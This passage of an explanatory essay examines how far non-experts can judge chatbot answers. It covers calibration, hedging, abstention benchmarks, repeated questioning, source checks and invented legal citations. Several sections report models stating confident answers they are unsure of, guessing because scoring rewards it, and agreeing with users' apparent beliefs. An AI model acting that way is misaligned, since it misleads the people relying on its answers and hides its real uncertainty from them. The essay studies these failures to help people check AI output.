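| Bean and colleagues, suggested conditions | 69% | 56% | 0.56 |

The percentages for Steyvers and colleagues are calculated from how often participants changed an answer and how often the model had been right when they did. The row for Bean and colleagues assumes that every condition a participant named came from the conversation, which can't be entirely true. Yes-or-no decisions don't show differences in confidence, which is probably one reason participants in the first study scored about 0.59 on their probability estimates but only 0.54 on their choices.

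Even so, the values are similar across tasks that included exam questions, puzzles and medical symptoms, ranging from 0.48 to 0.56 apart from the group with a reward and feedback. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit changed how well people distinguished right advice from wrong, although the 0.48 for people under time pressure looks worse than guessing.

An AUC this close to 0.5 means a user's judgement does little to filter out errors. Suppose someone follows 92.7% of right answers and 79.8% of wrong ones, as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If the model is right half the time, about 54% of the answers they follow will be right. If it is right 95% of the time, 95.7% will be. In both cases, the reliability of the answers they follow comes almost entirely from the model.

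### When people trust too little

Before chatbots, studies usually found that people give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's, when an average of the two would be more accurate. An early study of ChatGPT, Peter Zhang's *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (2023), found something similar. Zhang had 118 students answer multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects, then showed them a GPT model's advice and let them revise. The students gave the advice less than half the weight they should have, and would have scored better by trusting it more.

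The timing of the advice may partly explain the contrast between that study and the film experiments. Zhang's students had already committed to an answer when the advice arrived. In the film experiments, people could see the advice before they wrote anything, and in the last one they could not avoid seeing it. The students may also have had more reason to trust their own knowledge, since they were answering questions on academic subjects rather than trying to recall details such as a turtle's colour.

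Underreliance shows up in the newer experiments too. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 7% of right answers in the first experiment, 20% in the second when they had no time limit, and 12% in the third when they had no reward. Not asking the AI led to more wrong answers than rejecting its right ones. In the first experiment, people with the chat still got 29% of the puzzles wrong when it was set to give them the right answer, and at least 25 of those 29 percentage points came from puzzles for which they never opened it. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used it once or not at all. Not asking isn't strictly underreliance, since there is no answer to reject, but people who don't ask also miss right answers the AI would have given them.

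People's prior views of AI affected which mistake they made. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more opened the chat and followed its wrong answers more often. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers in that experiment, but this relationship did not appear in the second. Persuading everyone to be more sceptical would therefore protect some people from bad advice but lead others to reject good advice.

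### What money and feedback change

Participants in online studies earn little and lose nothing by being wrong, so they may not try very hard. Shaw and Nave tested this by paying participants for accuracy, as did Marcoccia and colleagues.

In the film experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Explaining these payoffs once, at the start, had no significant effect on how often people declined. When the researchers repeated the explanation before every question, in Experiment 3, the share of questions people declined rose from 32% to 41% without the AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Participants also asked the AI for help less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share they got right with AI access rose from 11% to 16%.

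Based on those averages, a participant with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions and a participant without it about 3 cents, while anyone who answered "I don't know" throughout would have lost nothing. Under these rules, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is more than half. Participants with the AI answered 92% of the questions and got about one in six of those right, so most of them must have thought the advice was far better than it was, or not considered their chance of being right.

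Shaw and Nave's incentives worked better. In their third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% among participants with neither reward nor feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Faulty advice still hurt their results, though. They solved 46% of the puzzles for which the chat was set to give a wrong answer, compared with 64% of those they had to do without it.

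The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which chatbot users usually lack. The two studies' results probably also differ because the answers were not equally easy to check. A person who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices and see that the total is $1.20, but someone unsure what Monica drives in a film can only search their memory or look elsewhere. Paying people to be careful should help most when they can check the answer themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere.

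The puzzles are not a pure test of non-experts, because many participants were able to judge the answers and apparently didn't. Someone asking about an unfamiliar rash may try hard and still be unable to judge the answer. The 0.67 with reward and feedback is therefore better read as a measure of how well people do when they have both a reason to check answers and a way to do it.

A real medical decision has far higher stakes than any of these payments. Bean and colleagues point out that people acting out a scenario feel none of the urgency or stress of a real emergency. Fear might make people check more carefully, but it might also rush them.

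### Newer models

Apart from Step 3.5 Flash, the models in these four studies date from 2024 or earlier. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their film questions, and all three were often right. Repeating the experiment with one of these models would presumably show much less harm.

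All three still got Monica's vehicle wrong. GPT-5.5's answer was that she rode a scooter, and Gemini's was that she had no car and took the bus. Claude's answer cited the Internet Movie Car Database and named a 2016 Toyota Auris hybrid. Her car is a Toyota, but not that one. Someone who hadn't seen the film would have little reason to doubt any of these answers on its own, and might well trust Claude's most because it gave a source and a model year.

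It is harder to say whether people have become any better at spotting the mistakes that remain, and tests without human participants are a poor way to find out. Bean and colleagues tried two such tests on the models in their study. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. In the other test, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. A newer model's higher exam score is good evidence that it knows more medicine, but only another trial with real users would show how much of that knowledge they get from it.

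## What the model's own signs of doubt are worth

In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did. Chatbots don't normally display that confidence, but users may be able to infer some of it. The model may hedge, state a percentage when asked, decline to answer, or give a different answer when asked again. How useful each of these signs is depends on what produces it.

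### Hedging words

A model writes "might" or "I'm not certain" for the same reason it writes anything else: those words were probable at that point in the text. Sometimes they were probable because the model had little information to work from. But people also hedge out of habit, especially in medical and legal writing, and a model trained on their text will reproduce the habit. GPT-4o hedged when it suggested a migraine to the participant acting out a brain haemorrhage, and GPT-3 wrote that lung surgery was "not guaranteed" to help, but neither hedge showed what was wrong with the advice.

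Training on human ratings, by contrast, can discourage a model from expressing doubt. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident answers to uncertain ones, so when a model is unsure, a plausible invention can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. A model's hedges therefore reflect a mixture of real uncertainty, imitation and raters' preferences.

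Users can see hedges, and the opening phrases that Steyvers and colleagues tested changed how confident people were. But in ordinary chatbots, such phrases may not match the model's internal confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. An unhedged statement from a recent model is therefore weak evidence that it had good grounds for the statement.

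A hedge about a specific date or dose at least tells the user what to check, but a general warning doesn't help them choose between answers. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the documentation for a model from September 2026, lists hallucinations among the model's known limitations. Such warnings may also make people reject good answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarises a study by Bo and colleagues in which several ways of changing how people use a model's advice reduced overreliance but did not make people's reliance more appropriate overall.

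### Stated percentages

A user can also ask the model to state how sure it is as a percentage. The model generates this number as text, so it may not match the model's internal probabilities, even though it looks like a measurement. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes research suggesting that such numbers partly imitate the way people write about confidence.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models held useful information about their own accuracy that their stated percentages mostly left out. While a model works, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. One direction in this space tracked well whether the model's answer was right. The model's stated confidence lay along another direction, almost at right angles to the first (the cosine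 similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). When the researchers read off the estimate of accuracy from the first direction and adjusted the model so that its stated confidence matched, calibration improved considerably. A chatbot user can't make this adjustment, but a developer could.

Small models are the worst at stating how confident they should be. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. The spread of probabilities over possible next tokens separates their right and wrong answers substantially better.

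Larger models vary a great deal. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which were written for the test and kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Some questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Others asked for a calculation or for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest had answers that were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered the whole set three times, giving its confidence in each answer as a percentage.

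The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Someone who picks one of four options at random and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average.

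| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| A human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing, stating 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly recent model, which stated either about 25% or between 80 and 100% for nearly every answer. Good and bad models give equally precise percentages when users ask for them. Within each family the larger models did better, so someone using a cheaper version should put less weight on the percentage it gives.

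Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the best scorers, got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, which is lower and therefore better, so its percentages must have carried some information about which answers were right. That information may be of limited use, because the questions were of very different kinds. A model could get much of this improvement by being sure about arithmetic and unsure about kiosks, even if it couldn't tell a right calculation from a wrong one.

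ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that accuracy and calibration come apart, partly because the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That point is thin, since the two leading models have the same score to three decimal places. The models that lost to random guessing despite reasonable accuracy are much better evidence. The human comparison rests on one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question, so it says little about people in general. Developers have also released successors to the best models in the table, and the results for Flash-Lite are a warning against assuming that a newer model's percentages are better.

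### What a displayed score changes

A developer with better confidence estimates could show one beside every answer. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues tried this before chatbots, with a conventional AI system. Seeing the scores made people's trust better calibrated, but their decisions were no more accurate. People still couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when both had the same score.

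Steyvers and colleagues found that participants could recognise a chatbot's doubtful answers but didn't know enough to replace them. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, and it gives the other 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. A user who can do no better than guess at random should follow every answer, and will get 75 right with or without the confidence scores.

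The scores become useful when the user can do something other than follow the model. Someone who would be right 70% of the time on the doubtful half should answer those questions themselves and follow the model on the rest, which would get 80 right rather than 75. Leaving questions unanswered can also help. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses three, following every answer gives 75 − 75 = 0 points, while following only the answers at 90% gives 45 − 15 = 30. Zhang's result is therefore a good reason to expect little from confidence scores when a person must choose at once and has no knowledge to add, but a poor reason to hide them from people who can ask a doctor or wait.

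### Why training and scoring reward guessing

An unsure model should say that it doesn't know, but models often guess instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

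Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when the model learns from a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only from text that states it. Some birthdays appear many times in the text, some once and many never. Alan Turing devised a way to use the share of facts seen exactly once to estimate how much a sample has missed. Kalai and colleagues use it to prove a lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model fresh from this stage to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in the text was true. The proof assumes that the model reproduces the statistics of its training text reasonably well, so the bound doesn't apply to a model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

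Later training could teach the model to decline when it is unsure, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, and developers who want high scores will tend to produce models that guess.

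Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and tell the model the rule in advance. One chooses a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer then costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering beats declining when

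$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, when } p>t$$

The penalty is 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when *t* is 0.75 (although the paper prints 2), and 9 points when *t* is 0.9. With a 3-point penalty, an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so the model should decline. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties for the same purpose.

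The logic is sound, and simple enough that Kalai and colleagues call their proof trivial. It shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from that incentive. Developers choose their own training rewards and could penalise wrong answers even if public leaderboards don't. Even if the benchmarks changed, raters would still prefer confident answers. Search doesn't remove the problem either, because the usual scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

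### Abstention in current models

One large benchmark already penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, tests models on 6,000 questions across 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong answers, and declining to answer doesn't affect it. In the terms above, the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

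Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero, with Claude 4.1 Opus highest at 4.8. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

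The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined. In April, Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.20 first with the lowest rate, 17%. On the new version of the benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4%. But a model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knew very few of the answers.

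A more helpful figure for users is how often the model is right when it does answer. The published scores let us calculate this for two of the leading models. The figures below are approximate because the published scores are rounded, and the last column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
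| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, but when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 69% of the time. An answer from Carbon is much better evidence on these questions than one from Fable 5.1, because Carbon declines so often. Which model is better depends on how much a mistake matters. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Carbon 59. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, since a model told about the larger penalty might have declined more often.

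Developers' own reports also show how much depends on when a model declines to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. In September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. Opus 5 likewise hallucinated slightly more than Opus 4.8 despite being more accurate overall, whereas Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. A user who has learned how far to trust one version's answers may have to learn this again for the next version.

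All of these questions are deliberately hard, and Anthropic's tests did not let the models search the web, so error rates in everyday use are probably much lower. Aigazine reports that in OpenAI's tests on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses contained at least one major error, down from 8.8% for GPT-5.1. These figures need independent confirmation because OpenAI ran the tests itself and used an AI grader with web access. They also can't be compared directly with the benchmark figures because the tests cover a different range of questions.

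A big advantage of abstention over hedges and percentages is that the reader has to do almost nothing. When a model declines to answer, a non-expert has no wrong answer to follow. This matters because participants in the film experiments rarely declined once an answer was in front of them. Some users will no doubt be annoyed and ask a chatbot that always answers, which gives developers another reason to keep abstentions rare.

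A refusal doesn't always indicate doubt. In ConfidenceBench, most refusals to supply a word from a book were about copyright. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a set of tests with unanswerable questions, which found that training a model to reason at length can make it worse at declining to answer.

### Asking the same question again

Anyone can look for signs of doubt in a model by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday. None of the dates looked wrong on its own, but they can't all be right. A model chooses its tokens partly by chance, so when it has little information about a question, it will often give a different answer each time.

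Semantic entropy turns this into a number. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary invented answers. One puts the same question to the model several times and groups the answers by meaning, usually with the help of another model that checks whether two answers imply each other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into one group, since a difference in wording says nothing about doubt. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

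$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\ln p_k$$

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give ln 10, or about 2.30.

An ordinary user can paste the same question into a few new conversations and see whether the answers agree. Asking again in the same conversation is less useful because the model's input then includes its first answer, which it may repeat, or abandon because the user seems doubtful. Asking only twice isn't enough. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time, a second 20% and a third 10%, two tries will agree 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), while five tries will all agree only about 17% of the time.

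Agreement is much weaker evidence than disagreement. The method detects answers that vary, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time, perhaps because it learned a common misconception or because of how it works. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, but the correct answer is 1. Even an equal split between those two answers would give an entropy of 0.69, lower than in the example above, where seven of the ten answers might well be right. The model seems to miscount because it reads tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts the letters reliably.

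The value of agreement between repeated answers therefore depends on how often a model repeats its errors. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right, and that when it is right, five repeated answers all agree 90% of the time. If all five agree on only 30% of the questions it gets wrong, agreement raises the chance of being right from 80% to 92%. If they agree on 80% of the questions it gets wrong, the chance rises only to 82%. When GPT-5 failed a task in METR's repeated runs, it often failed every time, but it may have made different mistakes, and those software tasks are very different from factual questions. Asking a different model can expose some errors that one model repeats.

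People seem to use contradictions when they notice them. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which inconsistencies in a model's explanations led people to rely less on its wrong answers. A contradiction between two separate replies would presumably have a similar effect. It is easy to see when the answers are dates, but can be harder to see in medical advice. Two replies may recommend rest, fluids and a painkiller in nearly the same words, while only one adds that a sudden headache needs an ambulance. A reader who compares them line by line will find the difference without any medical knowledge, but someone who reads only for the gist may conclude that they agree.

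## Checks that need no domain knowledge

Verification tests an answer against something outside the text that states it, such as a cited document or a calculator, whereas comparing two of a model's replies only tests the model against itself. Non-experts can often verify an answer because checking it can take much less knowledge than producing it. Few people could say offhand which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 and 97 do. For other answers, such as that a headache is harmless, people at home have no quick way to confirm them.

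### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost. Let *q* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of the check in time or money. Most checks miss some errors, so let *d* be the share of errors that this one exposes. It is worth making when

$$q\,d\,L>c$$

Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that their passport meets the entry rules for a trip, and a mistake would cost them an $800 flight. Looking up the rule on the destination government's website would expose any mistake and takes five minutes, which the traveller values at $2. The check is worth making if the answer has more than a 1 in 400 chance of being wrong. Users rarely know this probability, but they don't need a precise figure here, since few people would be 99.75% sure of a chatbot's answer. If the same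 traveller asks for a pleasant café and a bad choice would cost them $3, a five-minute check is worth making only if the recommendation has more than a two in three chance of being wrong.

The rule assumes that someone who finds an error can act on it, such as by renewing the passport or asking a person who knows. It also doesn't specify who bears the loss, which matters when one person makes the check and another suffers from the mistake.

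### Following up a source

When an answer cites sources, the easiest check is whether they exist. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can invent a source, attribute an invented answer to a real source, or cite a page that only cites the original. Checking that the source exists catches only the first problem. To find the others, the user has to open the source and read the relevant part.

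Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by LawDistrict of 3,609 errors that AI tools had introduced into filings. Invented cases made up 53% of them, misdescribed real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Looking up every case would have exposed about half of the errors, and searching the real decisions for the quoted words would have exposed most of the false quotations. Neither check requires legal knowledge. Courts probably notice an invented case more easily than a misdescribed one, so misdescriptions may be more common than these figures suggest.

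Real cases that the AI has misdescribed are harder for a non-expert to catch. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that such a case passes an existence check, and that a quick skim may seem to confirm the AI's description because the case concerns a related area of law. Even a genuine quotation can mislead, since judges often set out an argument before rejecting it.

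*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains how to catch each kind of mistake. A free lookup tool from Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published the guide, finds cases that don't exist, and a careful reading shows whether a case supports the point. A citator, a service that usually requires a paid subscription, shows whether a later court overturned a decision. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can spot a weak argument. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to. Source checks can't find a mistake like that, because every case in the brief may be real.

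References can mislead users who don't open them. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which users tended to trust answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Their trust typically fell once they checked the references and found them inaccurate.

### Trying the answer out

A user can test some answers directly, by running a program or putting a solution back into the problem. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, adding the two prices takes less thought than finding the right answer.

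Substituting an answer back into a problem can show that it fits the problem as stated, but not that it is complete. If a chatbot says that the solution to *x*² = 5*x* is 5, substituting 5 gives 25 on both sides, but zero is also a solution. Substitution also does not show that the chatbot set up the right problem. Someone who asks what a loan will cost each month may confirm every step of the arithmetic without noticing that the chatbot left out a fee.

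Running a program shows only what it does with the inputs the user tries. A program that counts the days between two dates may work for every date in an ordinary year and fail in a leap year. Unusual inputs are therefore more likely to reveal errors, but inexperienced users may not think of them. Even the students who tested programs in the study by Wen and colleagues often accepted incorrect programs.

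### Looking at what others say

Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched professional fact-checkers, historians and university students evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on a page and studied it closely. The fact-checkers soon left it and opened new tabs to read about the organisation behind it on other sites, a habit for which Wineburg and McGrew coined the term "lateral reading". The fact-checkers reached sounder conclusions in less time.

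Someone who rereads a chatbot's answer for signs of trouble is making the same mistake as the historians, since anything in the answer may be there only because it is persuasive. Searching for the claim elsewhere is better, but it takes longer than checking a website. A website usually has an organisation behind it, whose reputation the reader can look up and apply to the whole site. A chatbot's overall reputation is little help in judging any one answer, so the user has to look up each important claim separately.

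The Oxford medical study gives some indirect support for lateral reading, which means checking a claim against other sources. Participants without a chatbot, who mostly used search engines, did better at naming a relevant condition than those with one. The support is only indirect because they searched instead of asking a chatbot, not to check its answers. Lateral reading also fails when other pages repeat the same misconception or copy one another, and people will find little on questions about their own circumstances.

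### Asking a second model

Asking another chatbot is quicker than searching, but the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong a share *e* of the time, and both are wrong on a share *j* of the questions. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{1-2e+j}{1-2e+2j}$$

If each model is wrong on 20% of the questions, the value of agreement depends on how often they are wrong together.

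| Both models wrong | They agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of questions (independent errors) | 68% | 94% |
| 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the second model adds nothing, although its constant agreement might be very reassuring.

Different models probably share some errors, because developers train them on much of the same text. Most models made the same mistake on one of the environmental science trap questions, and some of the falsified software definitions fooled every model tested. The researchers designed those questions to mislead, so ordinary questions may produce fewer shared errors.

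The film experiments are more encouraging. The three newer models were all wrong about Monica's vehicle, but each gave a different answer, so anyone who had asked all three would have known something was wrong. Models that err are less likely to give the same answer when a question has many possible wrong ones, so agreement on such questions is stronger evidence than the table suggests. As with repeating a question to the same model, disagreement is more useful than agreement, though it doesn't show which answer is right. It also helps to ask the second model without mentioning the first answer, since models tend to agree with what users seem to believe.

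Giving a model access to reliable records can help more than adding another model that lacks that access. Hicks describes a connector that lets AI assistants look up cases in CourtListener, a public archive of court records. But the assistant can still misuse the records it finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering.

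### Testing a model on questions with known answers

Instead of checking each answer, a user can ask a model some questions they already know the answers to and see how it does. The result is easy to overestimate. Suppose it gets all twenty right. A model with an error rate of *e* does this with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>20</sup>, provided its errors are independent of one another. The highest error rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

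$$(1-e)^{20}=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad e=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.139$$

A model that answers all twenty questions on a test correctly could still be wrong about 14% of the time, or one answer in seven. That is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For longer tests with no mistakes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 correct answers in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. One mistake in twenty raises the limit from 14% to about 22%.

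Even these limits apply only if the test questions resemble the ones the user will later rely on the model to answer, and often they don't. People tend to know the answers to questions about their own work or well-known facts, but they need a chatbot for other subjects. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of the questions a user can check and 20% of those they can't. It has a 67% chance of a perfect score on twenty questions from the first group, but that score is almost no evidence of how it will do on the second. A user who trusts the model on the second group because of that score is applying the human generalization function again, with a larger sample.

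A better test is to ask the system questions from the unfamiliar subject that already have established answers. Before asking a chatbot about a tax return, for instance, a user could give it worked examples from the tax authority's guidance with the answers removed, then compare its answers with the published ones. This doesn't require knowing tax law. But the model may have seen the examples in training, in which case it will do better on them than on the user's own return. Changing the amounts reduces this problem, but only a user who can follow the method can recalculate the correct answers.

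Despite these limits, short tests are good at identifying unreliable models. A model that is wrong 30% of the time has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting all twenty questions right. A user who finds several mistakes can stop testing and treat the model as unreliable, at least for questions of that kind.

### Invented court citations

Invented cases would almost never reach a court if people made every check that was easy and worthwhile. Anyone can look up a case by its name or number, and lawyers have a professional duty to read what they cite. Legal expertise can't replace the lookup. The researcher Damien Charlotin says in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that no lawyer knows all past cases, so the only way to find out whether one exists is to check.

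The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline. In June 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the penalty was $5,000, and Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance".

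Charlotin, of the business school HEC Paris, has since built a database of such decisions, mostly ones in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It contained 2,334 decisions in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The count can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. Charlotin doesn't think the number is large, all things considered.

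By Vaquill AI's count, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in October. Some of them may not have known that a chatbot could invent a case, or where to look one up. Lawyers, who appear in 587 of the entries, do not have that excuse. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable*, in which 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had run the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, although he had access to legal research tools through a bar library. After the court demanded an explanation, he filed two more documents containing invented cases. The judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59.

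If each lookup takes two minutes, checking sixty cases takes two hours. At $575 an hour, the rate the court accepted for the opposing lawyer, the check would have cost $1,150. By the cost rule, it would have been worthwhile if there was at least a 3% chance of the payment he eventually had to make, even without counting his client's loss.

For most lawyers, though, the financial penalty is much smaller. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among the 158 American entries involving lawyers that recorded a dollar figure above $1. If a lawyer considered only that amount, two hours of checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of incurring it were at least 38%. Damage to their reputation may matter more, but clients, opponents and courts bear much of the loss. Someone can therefore skip a check that is clearly worthwhile overall because they would bear little of the loss.

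Some lawyers don't check a model's citations because they believe the model. Effort can't be the only reason, because developers can already use Free Law Project's tools to look up every citation in a brief at once. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. He asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it, believing it was accurate. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. The lawyer had treated the quotations his clerk found as a fault in one draft rather than as evidence about the tool's reliability.

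A warning doesn't always change what people do. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented case promised it wouldn't happen again, then cited more in the next sentence. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing clients there. The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) reports that a "cursory" look at the court's own database would have exposed many of her errors. Judges' offices make the same mistake. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law clerk used AI to draft a Mississippi federal judge's order, which cited a nonexistent appeal decision.

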